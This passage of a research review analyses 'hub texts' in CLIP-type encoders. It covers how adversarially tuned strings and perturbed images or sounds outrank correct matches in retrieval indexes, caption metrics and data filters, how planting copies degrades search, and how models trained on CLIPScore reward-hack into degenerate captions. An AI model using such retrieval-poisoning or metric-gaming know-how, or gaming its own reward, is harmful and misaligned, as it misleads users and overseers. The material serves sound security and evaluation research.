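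This bonus predicted which names became hubs. Its rank correlation with the number of images assigned to each name averaged 0.74 over the ten data sets. At α = 0.5, accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than without the shift. At the worst setting for each data set, 33,804 correct answers became wrong, and five class names received an average of 67.2% of them. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus, the answers became less concentrated on all ten data sets, and most of the data sets regained some of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that the bonus helps cause the hubs.

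Smaller shifts often spread the answers more evenly instead. CLIPRefine, which reduces the gap through further training, also avoided the heavy concentration. Sato and colleagues limit their claims to classification and say that reducing the gap may well help retrieval.

*TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) looked for directions in which CLIP's image and text encoders agree more on wrong matches than on correct ones. The two strongest roughly follow the modality gap and the overall mean of the embeddings. Removing both made retrieval worse in all 24 CLIP models tested, by an average of 48.6 points on a 600-point scale (the sum of six recall figures). Shrinking them by 10% improved retrieval in all 24, by an average of 7.8 points.

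The full TowerBridge method, which slightly shrinks a quarter of all directions, reduced hubness in all 21 models that Alomari and colleagues tested. The median share of failed caption searches that returned a hub image fell from 28% to 19%, while the median size of the gap changed by only 0.1%. This shows that hubness can fall while the gap stays almost the same size, but the result may not apply to hub texts because these were natural hubs among images.

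Closing the gap does help when one index holds both images and texts, because the gap makes items of the same kind as the query rank too high. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports a significant improvement from subtracting the mean image vector from every image vector and the mean text vector from every text vector. Sharma and Saxena found the same in searches for the matching item of the other kind, where ranking quality rose from 0.0002 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

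Subtracting the means lowered average recall in ordinary image-text search by 1.4 percentage points in Sharma and Saxena's tests and by about 3.4 points in Alomari and colleagues' tests. It should also greatly limit how highly a hub text can score, because it brings the mean image embedding close to zero, and with it the highest average cosine any text can reach.

### Words that fit almost any photograph

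All three strings that Deguchi and colleagues print for OpenAI's encoders contain "photo" or "photographer". The researchers presume that words like these are frequent in CLIP's training data, and suggest that hub texts may result from how that data is distributed.

The photography words in these strings probably came from the inversion model, since the search doesn't start from a random string and "color photo" was already in the earliest ViT-B/32 string that Deguchi and colleagues list. The words are unlikely to be there by chance. If 20 of CLIP's 49,408 tokens had to do with photography, a random string of 23 tokens would contain one of them less than 1% of the time.

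The fact that "photo" survived the search doesn't make it special, because no single replacement would have improved the final string at any position.

To test whether "photo" matters, one could replace it with many random tokens, measure how far the score falls, and repeat this for every other position. If the score falls much further when "photo" is replaced, the word contributes more than the other tokens. This would need almost no new computation, since the search already scored every possible replacement in its last rounds.

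Even if "photo" does matter, the reason may be that it describes every image in MSCOCO, not that it is common in the training data. Tuning strings on drawings would help to separate these explanations. "Photo" should still appear if frequency is the reason, but words such as "drawing" should replace it if meaning is. Each search should start from several texts that don't mention any kind of picture, because the starting text could otherwise decide the result.

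### Does word order matter?

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP matches each description to the right object. A bag-of-words model treats a text as an unordered collection of words, so for a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it can't distinguish the correct caption from "a blue square and an orange triangle".

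CLIP did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It scored the correct caption higher for 56% of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and for 50% and 51% of images in two collections of computer-generated animals.

The embeddings do contain information about which colour goes with which object. For the scenes of simple shapes, a linear classifier could identify an object's colour from the image embedding 96% of the time and from the text embedding 100% of the time. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a matrix to transform the text embeddings, leaving CLIP unchanged. This raised accuracy at choosing the correct caption from 58% to 95% on scenes not used in training. Word order therefore affects CLIP's text embeddings, but when it only changes which colour goes with which object, it has little effect on their cosine similarity with an image's embedding.

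If word order matters little, the search can choose each token for its effect on the score without having to form a sentence. This may help to explain why a hub text can be ungrammatical. The ViT-B/32 string contains both "color" and "bw", a common abbreviation for "black and white".

Insensitivity to word order doesn't explain why the score is so high. Even if an encoder ignores word order, a text containing "kitchen" should match a picture of a kitchen better than one containing "croc" instead. The experiment also used ordinary words in readable captions, so it provides little evidence about fragments such as "dishstaged".

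Unrelated words could conceivably combine like the images in the hub embedding, with their separate meanings largely cancelling out and leaving what they have in common. A simple first test would be to score the same 23 tokens in many random orders. If the average stayed near 0.84, the score would depend mainly on which tokens are used. If it fell towards 0.38, roughly the score of a caption paired with a random image, the exact order would be essential.

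### What is established

Direct measurements show that the ViT-B/32 string lies outside the text cluster, that one central image can be closer to captions than their own images are, and that CLIP often can't tell when two objects' colours have been swapped. It is still conjecture that any of these causes a hub text's high score. Deguchi and colleagues say only that hubness may be related to the modality gap, and they leave the root cause to future work.

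The modality gap is the most promising explanation, because it lowers the scores of ordinary captions by about the same amount as the hub text's advantage over an unrelated caption. Running the same search on one encoder before and after closing the gap would test this directly.

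## What happens when such a string enters a search index?

Adding one copy of the ViT-B/32 string to an index of about 25,000 captions pushes a correct caption out of first place for about one image in sixteen. Adding a thousand copies does much more damage than adding one to the results below first place.

### One copy

Deguchi and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 and five of their ten encoders, each with its own string. They used every test image as a query, and the index held the human captions of all the test images. The correct results for an image were its own captions, usually five.

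The test used MTEB, a public toolkit for evaluating embedding models. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which describes the toolkit's image tasks, lists 5,000 images and 24,809 captions for MSCOCO. The 1,000 Flickr30k images match the size of the usual test set, which has 5,000 captions according to *ELIP* (2025).

This table gives precision at 1, in percent, before and after adding one copy of the string.

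| Encoder | MSCOCO: no copies | MSCOCO: one copy | Flickr30k: no copies | Flickr30k: one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 50.5 | 44.2 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14-336 | 57.0 | 52.4 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 64.7 | 59.7 | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 70.4 | 41.1 | 92.2 | 63.4 |
| AltCLIP | 57.9 | 50.4 | 85.5 | 69.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.4 | 54.2 | – | – |

Apple's encoder has the best results on both collections without the string and the worst with it. Its string had a win rate of only 41.1% on nocaps, but it still lowers the encoder's result by 28.8 points on Flickr30k, another collection that the search never used.

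SigLIP 2 loses 15.2 points, although its string's average score was only 0.025 higher than that of the human captions. Rankings depend only on the order of the scores, so a small lead can change the ranking in an encoder whose scores are all low.

One copy affects only the top of the list because it takes up one place. Every text below it moves down by one, so a correct caption drops out of the first 1,000 results only if it was in 1,000th place. Recall at 1,000 for ViT-B/32 stays at 99.0%. Precision at 5 falls from 34.2% to 33.3%, so about one image in 22 loses a correct caption from its first five results.

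As a control, Deguchi and colleagues added a random caption from the MSCOCO training set instead of the string. Precision at 1 for ViT-B/32 stayed at 50.5%, so adding a text is not enough by itself to cause the damage. But a random caption is a weak control, because some ordinary captions are probably natural hubs. A stricter one would add the training caption with the highest average similarity to the images.

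### A thousand copies

Identical texts have identical embeddings, so all copies of the string get the same score for a given image and appear together in the ranking. Suppose 40 captions outscore the string for some image. The 1,000 copies then fill places 41 to 1,040. A search that returns 1,000 results shows those 40 captions and 960 copies of the string, and leaves out any correct caption that scored lower than the string.

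Adding copies of such a string to the MSCOCO index lowers recall at 1,000 from 99.0% to 52.2% for ViT-B/32, although the copies make the index only 4% larger. Recall falls from 99.8% to 37.7% for SigLIP 2 and from 99.7% to 24.2% for Apple's encoder. On Flickr30k, recall for the five encoders falls from at least 99.8% to between 35.6% and 76.3%.

Adding a thousand copies of the random caption lowered recall at 1,000 only from 99.0% to 98.6%. These copies also rank together as a block, but far below the correct captions for most images.

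An attacker would usually need far fewer than 1,000 copies. Ten would fill a ten-result page from the string's position down, and five would do the same for a program that reads only five results. Adding 1,000 copies lowers ViT-B/32's precision at 5 to 27.5%, and adding five should have the same effect.

Extra copies don't reduce precision at 1, because the first copy already outranks any correct caption that the others would. For ViT-B/32, precision at 1 is 44.2% with one copy and 44.1% with 1,000. For AltCLIP on Flickr30k, it rises from 69.6% to 69.9%. Extra copies can't cause a rise, so the results seem to vary by a few tenths of a point for numerical reasons.

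Deguchi and colleagues chose 1,000 copies to imitate spam and pages mass-produced from templates. An index that removes exact duplicates would still contain one copy.

### How often does the string come first?

The fall in precision at 1 is only a lower bound on how often the string comes first. For ViT-B/32 on MSCOCO, the string comes first for between 6.3% and 55.8% of images.

The results with 1,000 copies of the string lower the upper bound on the share of images for which it ranks first. The copies fill every place below the string's first appearance, so any correct caption still in the first ten results must have outscored it. Mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results is 51.5%. Images with a correct caption in first place contribute 44.1 points, and images whose first correct caption is in second to tenth place contribute the other 7.4. Each image in the second group adds at most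 half as much as one in the first, so the second group must make up at least 14.8% of all images. The string can't rank first for any image in either group, so it ranks first for at most about 41%.

For Apple's encoder, the same calculation puts the string first for between 29% and 55% of the images.

In ViT-B/32, a correct caption ranked first for 50.5% of images before the string was added. The string displaced about one in eight of these captions, which is 6.3% of all images. If it displaces wrong captions equally often, a rough estimate within these bounds is that it ranks first for about 12% of all images in ViT-B/32 and about 42% in Apple's encoder.

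### Why a high win rate can cost so little precision

The ViT-B/32 string has a win rate of 78.6% against human captions, but it lowers precision at 1 by only 6.3 points. This is mainly because the win rate compares the string with one caption at a time, while a search compares it with all of them.

If the string's chance against each of an image's five captions were 78.6% and the five results were independent, it would beat all five only 30% of the time. (The captions describe the same picture, so the results aren't really independent, and the true figure is probably higher.)

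To rank first for an image, the string must also outscore all of the roughly 24,800 captions written for other images. Many MSCOCO photographs show similar scenes, so some of these captions fit the image very well.

Precision at 1 falls only when the string displaces a correct caption that had ranked first. Such a caption tends to have an unusually high score, so these images are some of the hardest for the string to rank first on.

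This explanation is sound but doesn't fit all the figures. AltCLIP's string has a win rate of only 52.1%, yet it lowers precision at 1 by 7.5 points, more than the ViT-B/32 string does.

### The two experiments disagree

Recall at 1,000 can be used to check the win rates. With 1,000 copies of the string in the index, a correct caption stays in the first 1,000 results only if it outscores the string. Recall should therefore be roughly 100% minus the win rate, or slightly lower, because a few correct captions rank below 1,000th place even without the string.

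| Encoder | Win rate on MSCOCO | Expected recall at 1,000 | Reported recall at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 52.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14-336 | 67.7% | 32.3% | 52.9% |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 58.2% | 41.8% | 54.5% |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| AltCLIP | 52.1% | 47.9% | 49.3% |

The figures from the search and captioning experiments agree only for AltCLIP. In the other four encoders, the string does worse against correct captions in the search experiment. Deguchi and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The same figures appear in the Japanese version they published in March 2026, so this isn't a misprint in the later paper.

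An error in calculating recall at 1,000 wouldn't fully explain the mismatch, because precision at 5 has the same problem. Each image has five correct captions, and with 1,000 copies of the string in the index, only the correct captions that outscore it can be in the first five results, so precision at 5 can't be higher than the share of correct captions that outscore the string. But precision at 5 is 27.5% for ViT-B/32, above the expected 21.4%, and 21.5% for Apple's encoder, more than twice the expected 10.0%.

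The win rate for ViT-B/32 isn't obviously wrong either, since it matches the average scores and their spread in the captioning experiment. More likely, the same string got different scores in the two experiments. In the captioning experiment, the string outscored the human captions by an average of 0.083. Assuming the same spread, the captions would need to lead by an average of about 0.006 for 52.2% of them to outscore the string, so the gap must have shifted by about 0.09 in CLIPScore, or 0.036 in cosine similarity.

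Several differences in set-up could cause such a shift, though all of these are conjecture:

- **A prefix.** Hessel and colleagues recommend putting "A photo depicts" before each caption when computing CLIPScore, because it slightly improves agreement with human ratings. If the search for the string used this prefix and the index didn't, the string would lose the opening words it was tuned to follow. But AltCLIP's string would probably have suffered too.
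- **Tokens and text.** The search chooses tokens, but an index stores text. When a program splits a run-together word like "dishstaged" into tokens again, it may not recover the ones that the search chose. The ViT-B/32 string also contains an invisible formatting character after "boarded", which text cleaning could remove. AltCLIP has a different text encoder, so this might not affect it.
- **Image preparation.** The two experiments may have resized or cropped the photographs differently. This would change the scores of ordinary captions as well, so it seems less likely to cause such a large shift.

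Any of these changes would tend to lower the string's scores more than the captions' scores, because the search tuned the string to one exact set-up. To find the cause, one could embed the string and a few images with both programs and compare the vectors.

If the captioning scores are right, the string can do more damage than the search results show. If the search scores are closer to what a real index would produce, the ViT-B/32 string outscores only about 48% of correct captions in search, and an attacker would need to know how the index prepares its texts to do better.

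For SigLIP 2, which has no published win rate, recall of 37.7% suggests that the string outscores about 62% of correct captions.

### Which searches are exposed?

A planted text can harm a search only if the search compares its queries with texts in the index. It can't harm a photo search in which someone types "red bicycle" and gets images back, because that index contains no texts. Using the hub text as the query would spoil only that one search. To attack a photo search, an attacker would need a hub image, like the ones Zhang and colleagues made.

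The vulnerable searches are those that start from an image and return text. Several published systems work this way, but Deguchi and colleagues tested their strings only on benchmark collections.

*SmallCap* (2022) describes a captioning program that embeds an image with CLIP, finds the k texts in a collection with the highest cosine similarity to it, and puts them into a prompt that ends with "This image shows". A language model then completes the sentence. The collection can contain any text that might help describe images, and a user can replace it without retraining the program. A hub text in the collection could therefore enter the prompt as an example of what similar images show.

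The language model also receives information from the image, so it might ignore the nonsense. But *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) notes that the choice of retrieved captions, and even their order, can affect the quality of the result.

*Retrieval-augmented Image Captioning* (2023) describes a similar program, EXTRA, which retrieves five captions for each image. Whenever a hub text outscored every caption in the collection, five copies of it could fill all five places. The researchers also tried searching for similar images and using their captions. This version retrieved more captions that didn't fit and produced worse descriptions, though it also used a different image encoder. Developers may therefore have a good reason to choose the kind of search that is vulnerable to hub texts.

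Such strings can also affect image tagging. *TAG* (2024) names each region of an image by retrieving the closest captions from a database, collecting their words, removing unsuitable ones, and picking the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to the region's.

A single hub text would probably do little harm here. It would add a few odd words, such as "croc", but each would still have to score highest on its own in the final comparison. Many copies would be worse, because they could displace the captions that contain the right word. It is also unclear how well a string tuned on whole photographs would match the embeddings of image regions.

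Retrieval for a language model can work the same way. The question-answering system in *CLIMB* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-L/14-336, one of the encoders with a known hub text, to fetch 64 passages from a Wikipedia collection by cosine similarity. It then selects five, favouring relevant passages that differ from one another, and gives the best of these to a language model.

Copies of one string should do poorly in the second step because they are identical. They could still displace useful passages from the 64 in the first step. If a query combines the image with a written question, the string's rank is harder to predict because the string was tuned on images alone.

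Some systems that take an image and return text are not vulnerable to hub texts. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) describes a system that compares the query image with other images, then returns the captions attached to the closest ones. It never compares the query with the captions, so a hub text's position in the embedding space gives it no advantage. The system would return a hub text only if it were attached to one of the closest images.

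*Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a system that also avoids comparing images with text. It uses CLIP to find the stored image most similar to the query image, which identifies the subject of the picture. It then searches the Wikipedia sections about that subject, using a separate text encoder to compare them with the user's written question. A string tuned to be close to CLIP's image embeddings has no particular advantage in either step.

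## What else depends on the same similarity score?

Outside search, programs also use CLIP similarity to grade captions, to select training data and to reward models during training. Deguchi and colleagues measured how their string affects caption grades. Nobody has tested it in a data filter or a training run, so we can only estimate its effects there from other evidence.

### Grading captions

A captioning system could ignore its input and print the same string for every image. Deguchi and colleagues in effect scored such a system by pairing one string with every test image and averaging the results. On MSCOCO, it would outscore the human captions in all ten encoders.

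The string probably wouldn't win a captioning contest that also used other measures. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* that most captioning work has compared systems using measures such as BLEU and CIDEr, which reward words and phrases that a caption shares with human references. The string shares almost nothing with a typical MSCOCO caption, so its CIDEr score should be close to zero, but CIDEr can't be computed for images without references. The organisers might also notice that the entry gives every image the same caption.

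CLIPScore is also widely used to evaluate generated images, according to *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Here the prompt is fixed and the entrant supplies the image, so a hub text is no use, and an entrant would need an image that scores highly with any prompt. Chen and colleagues optimised the pixels of one image against ten prompts about famous artworks and reported an average CLIPScore gain of 42.7%.

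Earlier work found that caption metrics can agree well with human judgments and still be easy to fool. In Ma and colleagues' Flaws Caption test, a metric must pick the correct description from a set that includes corrupted ones. All the mainstream metrics that don't use reference captions scored below 60 points.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar split among metrics that compare a text with a reference text. They rewrote texts in ways that add no information, such as appending filler sentences or exaggerating every claim, and checked whether the scores rose. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but they gave significantly higher scores to the rewritten texts in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model. Two metrics based on mutual information, which measures how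 much one thing reveals about another, did so in none of the tests.

Those two metrics ask a language model whether a text x matches its own reference y, and subtract the answer for an unrelated reference y⁻:

S = T(x, y) − T(x, y⁻)

A text that would suit any reference gains nothing from this subtraction. The same method should work against a hub text in CLIP. In ViT-B/32, a human caption would still score about 0.15 on average after the subtraction. A fixed string would average exactly 0 over a whole data set, because the same string is paired with every image.

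The two metrics may still have hub texts of their own, because the 30 tests used fixed kinds of rewriting. Xu and colleagues recommend adding tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score, and searching for a hub text is one such test.

### Choosing training data

Many images on the web come with unrelated text, so people who build training sets often compute the cosine between each image and its text, then discard the pairs below a threshold.

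Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues set the similarity threshold for LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs, at 0.3 after looking at examples. Their paper, *LAION-400M* (2021), doesn't name the CLIP model they used. *T-MARS* (2023) identifies it as OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but gives the threshold as 0.281. The 0.281 may be a mix-up, because *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.281 for DataComp, a benchmark for comparing data filters.

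*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used a similarity threshold of 0.28 with ViT-B/32 for English texts, and 0.26 with a multilingual version of CLIP for the rest. This removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates and left just under 6 billion.

On MSCOCO, the ViT-B/32 string's cosine similarities with the images average 0.337, with a standard deviation of 0.032. If the similarities follow a bell curve, the calculated share of images with which the string would pass is about 87% at a threshold of 0.3 and about 96% at 0.28. For human captions, which have the same spread around a lower average, the calculated shares are 54% and 77%.

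The hub texts for other encoders also have average cosines above the thresholds in use. All cosines in this table are averages on MSCOCO images. The DataComp threshold keeps the top 30% of image-text pairs. The last row is for *WAON* (2025), a dataset of 155 million Japanese image-text pairs.

| Filter | Encoder | Threshold | Human captions | Hub text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.337 |
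| LAION-5B, English | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.28 | 0.304 | 0.337 |
| DataComp | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.260 |
| WAON | SigLIP 2 base | 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.162 |

The true pass rates could well be lower, because web images include logos, product shots and screenshots, which differ from MSCOCO photographs. On nocaps, the same calculation gives 79% for the ViT-B/32 string at a threshold of 0.3. A filter also works on stored text, as a search index does, and the string seems to have scored about 0.09 lower in the search experiment than in the captioning experiment. At that lower score, it would pass with only about half of the MSCOCO images.

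Language detection could also affect the score. LAION-5B sorted texts into English, other languages and "no language", and used the multilingual encoder for everything that wasn't English. If the detector didn't recognise the string as English, the score would come from an encoder the string was not tuned for.

Anyone can get a pair through a similarity filter and into a training set by captioning an image accurately, but a hub text could get in with thousands of images it doesn't describe. Training a new encoder on those pairs would move the text's embedding closer to the embeddings of all those images, which might make it a hub in that encoder too. How many pairs this would take is unknown.

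### What current filters use

Most methods for scoring CLIP training data still rely mainly on this cosine, according to *InfCLIP* (Ki and Chung, 2026). *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses the top 30% by ViT-L/14 similarity as the baseline for an AI agent to beat. Builders of image generators filter in the same way. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) describes a threshold of 0.20 with a multilingual CLIP, and *BlendFusion* (2026) describes an optional CLIPScore threshold for computer-rendered images with automatic captions.

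Some filters would be harder for a hub text to pass. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering with both Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2. If a pair must pass both filters, the hub text would have to score highly in both encoders.

To build *DanQing*, a set of about 100 million Chinese image-text pairs, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2026) discarded the highest-scoring pairs as well as the lowest, because the highest scores often came from images dominated by printed text. An upper limit probably wouldn't catch a hub text, because on the MSCOCO test images even the ViT-B/32 string's highest score is below that of the best human caption. Shen and colleagues also discarded texts that had no nouns or more than five unrecognised tokens. Such checks don't depend on CLIP similarity, so a high score doesn't help a text pass them.

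Some reasons to move away from the plain cosine also have nothing to do with attacks. Ki and Chung removed the tenth of the pairs with the highest cosines from a set of about three million and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, fell from 16.37% to 14.85%. Removing a random tenth lowered it to 15.04%, so the pairs with the highest cosines were hardly more useful for training than average ones. When they removed the top tenth by their own score, which also measures how distinctive a pair is and how relevant it is to the target task, accuracy fell to 9.17%.

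*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) uses CLIP similarity only for a first pass that keeps 70% of pairs, then ranks the remaining pairs by how much the match depends on individual phrases. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) replaces the similarity score with a trained classifier. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) uses Google's Gemini model to check whether each image shows what its prompt describes.

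One alternative directly targets items that match too many others. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) adds a normalisation term to correct overestimated similarities. Ki and Chung describe the resulting score as the sum of two shares. One of them compares the text's similarity to its own image with its similarity to all N images in a batch:

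q = exp(s(own image)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(image k)/τ)

For any text, these shares add up to 1 over the N images, so a hub text attached to a random image from the batch gets an average share of 1/N, however high its cosines are. The other share compares all the texts for one image. A hub text could still get a high share there, so the correction might be only partial.

### Training a model to raise the score

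Ma and colleagues used CLIPScore and four similar metrics as rewards for a captioning model. They first trained the model on human captions in the usual way. Then, for each image, the model produced one caption by always choosing the most probable next word (G) and another by sampling words at random (R). The reward for the random caption was

(M(R) − M(G)) / |M(G)|

where M is the metric. Training made the random caption more probable if the reward was positive and less probable if it was negative.

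After 20 passes through the training images, average CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) had risen from 73.5 to 77.2, but CIDEr had fallen from 110.5 to 52.6. The captions had become repetitive, and one for a picture of a baby elephant ends "a blue water can with some blue water can". The other four metrics also rose during training and produced similar faults.

These captions still describe their images, so the model had not found a hub text. It could hardly have found one like the ViT-B/32 string, because its vocabulary contained only 9,487 words, each appearing at least five times in the MSCOCO captions, and no fragments such as "dishstaged". This kind of training can also reinforce only the texts that the model happens to sample. It can still make a model collapse onto a single text, as happened with the translation model that Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT, but the captioning experiment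 shows a milder failure.

Ma and colleagues then retrained the metric, using the faulty captions as examples of wrong answers. On Flaws Caption, the retrained metric scored 38.2 points higher than the best existing one. Its rank correlation with expert ratings rose from 53.5 to 56.3, but fine-tuning on good captions alone raised it to 57.4. Choosing between the two versions by agreement with expert ratings would therefore favor the one trained without the faulty captions.

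The evidence for image generators is less direct. To test LAION-400M, its builders trained a small generator and used CLIP ViT-B/16 to keep the best 8 of 128 images for each caption. They report no degenerate results, but choosing from 128 images optimises the score only mildly. In FoCLIP, Chen and colleagues optimised the score much more strongly and found that images can score highly while being unrecognisable or unrelated to the prompt. Because they optimised pixels directly, their result doesn't show whether a generator trained on a CLIP reward would produce such images. Its earlier training might prevent it from doing so.

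The same kind of failure occurs outside image captioning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes language models trained to satisfy a list of criteria for medical answers. With one way of combining the criteria, the models' scores on that list rose, but they scored lower than the untrained model on separate criteria written by doctors.

### Can a second metric catch the problem?

A developer who has trained or filtered with one metric might use another for the final test. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail if the two metrics are related. The paper studies "metric interference" in machine translation, which occurs when the metric used to evaluate a system has also influenced its output.

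One experiment had a model generate 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence, then kept the one with the highest COMET score. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 for ordinary output to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Even translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Selecting by BLEURT score instead still distorted COMET scores, though less. The two metrics are closely correlated, so they probably share some errors. A comparison with human ratings showed the same kind of distortion in COMET.

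Filtering did less damage. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 80,000 sentence pairs selected from 10 million, either at random or using one of three metrics. On each metric, the highest score went to a model trained on data selected using that metric or a closely related one. But chrF also rose in two of the three cases, from 24.4 to as much as 26.6, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

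CLIP-type encoders are often related through their training data. LAION filtered its image-text pairs by their similarity scores in OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so an encoder trained on LAION data isn't a fully independent check on a captioner trained to raise its ViT-B/32 score. When reference captions exist, CIDEr is a better check because it compares words and doesn't use embeddings.

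## Are images, audio and raw vectors easier to turn into universal matches?

An attacker who can alter an image can usually make it match far more queries than a hub text does. The strongest published examples rank first for more than 80% of text queries when the attacker has a copy of the encoder. An attacker who can write vectors directly into a database needs no image or text, but the main study of this method inserted far more than one item.

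### Why pixels are easier to adjust than tokens

A pixel can change by a tiny amount, and a token can't. An image 224 pixels square, a common input size for CLIP-type encoders, has 150,528 colour values (three per pixel), each between 0 and 255. Let gₚ be the gradient of the score with respect to value p, which shows how fast the score rises as that value increases. If each value may change by at most ε, the best small change adds ε wherever gₚ is positive and subtracts it wherever gₚ is negative. The score then rises by about

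ε Σₚ |gₚ|

If changing one of an image's 150,528 pixel values by one level shifts the cosine by one ten-millionth, changing all of them by 16 levels would shift it by about 0.24. In ViT-B/32, the average difference in cosine between a correct caption and an unrelated one is only 0.15.

This estimate is accurate only near the starting image, so the attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step pushes a value past the limit, the attacker resets it to the limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

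Pixels are stored as whole numbers, but neighbouring values are almost identical, so an image can be changed in very small steps. Text can't, because there is no token partway between "dog" and "photo", and a 23-token string has only 23 positions to change. A gradient can suggest promising tokens, as in HotFlip, but the search still has to test them. Deguchi and colleagues say this difference makes hub texts harder to find than hub images or sounds.

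In ImageBind, the altered image made by Zhang and colleagues is about 30 degrees from its target, while the ViT-B/32 hub text is roughly 60 degrees from its own. This comparison is rough because the encoders and targets differ.

### One altered image against 25,000 captions

Zhang and colleagues began with an ordinary image x and the mean c of 100 caption embeddings, each scaled to length 1. They looked for the change δ that maximises

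cos(g(x + δ), c), with every |δₚ| ≤ 16

where g is the image encoder. Each search took 1,000 steps, and they repeated it 100 times for each encoder. They then added one altered image at a time to an index of 5,000 MSCOCO images and searched it with 25,000 captions, each of which has one correct image.

| Encoder | Correct image first, before | Correct image first, after | Altered image first |
|---|---|---|---|
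| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

In ImageBind, the altered image was the top result for 21,136 captions, about 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub (102). Like one copy of a hub text, it mostly affects only the top result. The share of captions with the correct image in the first ten results fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

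Making the change harder to see weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. With the change limited to 8 levels, the altered image still came first for 62.8% of captions in ImageBind. The figure rose to 90.5% with a limit of 32 and 91.5% with a limit of 64.

The choice of target matters more. Zhang and colleagues also aimed at the medoid, the sampled caption closest to all the others, but the resulting images ranked first for only 11.8% of captions. Aiming at the most typical real caption is therefore much less effective than aiming at the mean, which may not correspond to any caption.

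A sample of 100 captions was enough, and larger samples helped little. But the sample has to resemble the real queries. When the 100 captions described videos, the altered image ranked first for 35.8% of MSCOCO captions. The figure was 10.6% with descriptions of sounds and 4.8% with descriptions of birds.

An attacker can also target one subject and leave most other searches unaffected. Zhang and colleagues divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 groups with similar meanings and tuned an image to match the centre of one group. The image ranked first for every caption in its group and for 8.6% of unrelated ones. They seem to have tuned and tested these images on the same captions, so the perfect score is unsurprising. In a stricter test, they tuned the images on related captions from other collections, and the images ranked first for 72% to 97% of the targeted MSCOCO captions.

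### Sound clips and image-to-image search

The same method works on sound. One altered recording of a barking dog matches searches such as "A classical concert" and "Soothing jazz tunes". In an index of 816 clips, an altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of text queries in ImageBind and 58.0% in AudioCLIP. It ranked in the top ten for more than 80% of queries in both models.

Sound search was already poor in these encoders, though. Before the attack, ImageBind ranked the correct clip first for only 10.6% of queries and AudioCLIP for only 6.2%, so an altered clip had weak competition.

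Image-to-image searches are much harder to take over, probably because images are already fairly similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues used 5,724 bird photographs to search an index of 200 others. The altered image came first for between 4.1% and 20.0% of queries, depending on the encoder. With OpenCLIP ViT, the most resistant encoder, it came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

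The altered image still appeared in the first ten results for 67% to 91% of these queries. A randomly ranked image would appear there for about 5% of queries, because ten results are 5% of such a small index. A place in the first ten may be enough for someone who wants an advertisement on the first page.

### Do altered images work on other encoders?

Zhang and colleagues tuned images on three of their four encoders by averaging the three objectives, then tested them on the fourth. The images ranked first for 76.9% of captions when the fourth encoder was ImageBind and 76.2% when it was OpenCLIP ViT, but for only 0.2% when it was AudioCLIP and 0.1% when it was OpenCLIP ResNet-50. A random image would rank first for 0.02%.

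The two successes are poor evidence that the attack transfers to an unfamiliar encoder. ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP ViT's core image encoder, so whenever either was the test encoder, the attacker had already tuned the image on a closely related one. The results do show that an attacker can succeed with a similar encoder.

An attacker may need only a similar encoder, because many services build on a few public models. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image-to-image search application from the vector database company Pinecone. The application uses a private variant of CLIP, so they tuned their images on OpenCLIP ViT. The images came first for 7.5% of bird photographs and appeared in the first five results for 31.7%. With full access to the encoder, their images had come first about as often but appeared in the first five results for 45% to 62% of the photographs.

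They also tried an attack that uses neither gradients nor a substitute encoder. It makes random changes to an image, gets the new embedding from the target encoder, and keeps the changes that help. After up to 100,000 requests per image, the images came first for between 0.7% and 5.0% of captions. The attack worked to some extent on all four encoders but lost most of the advantage that images have over text.

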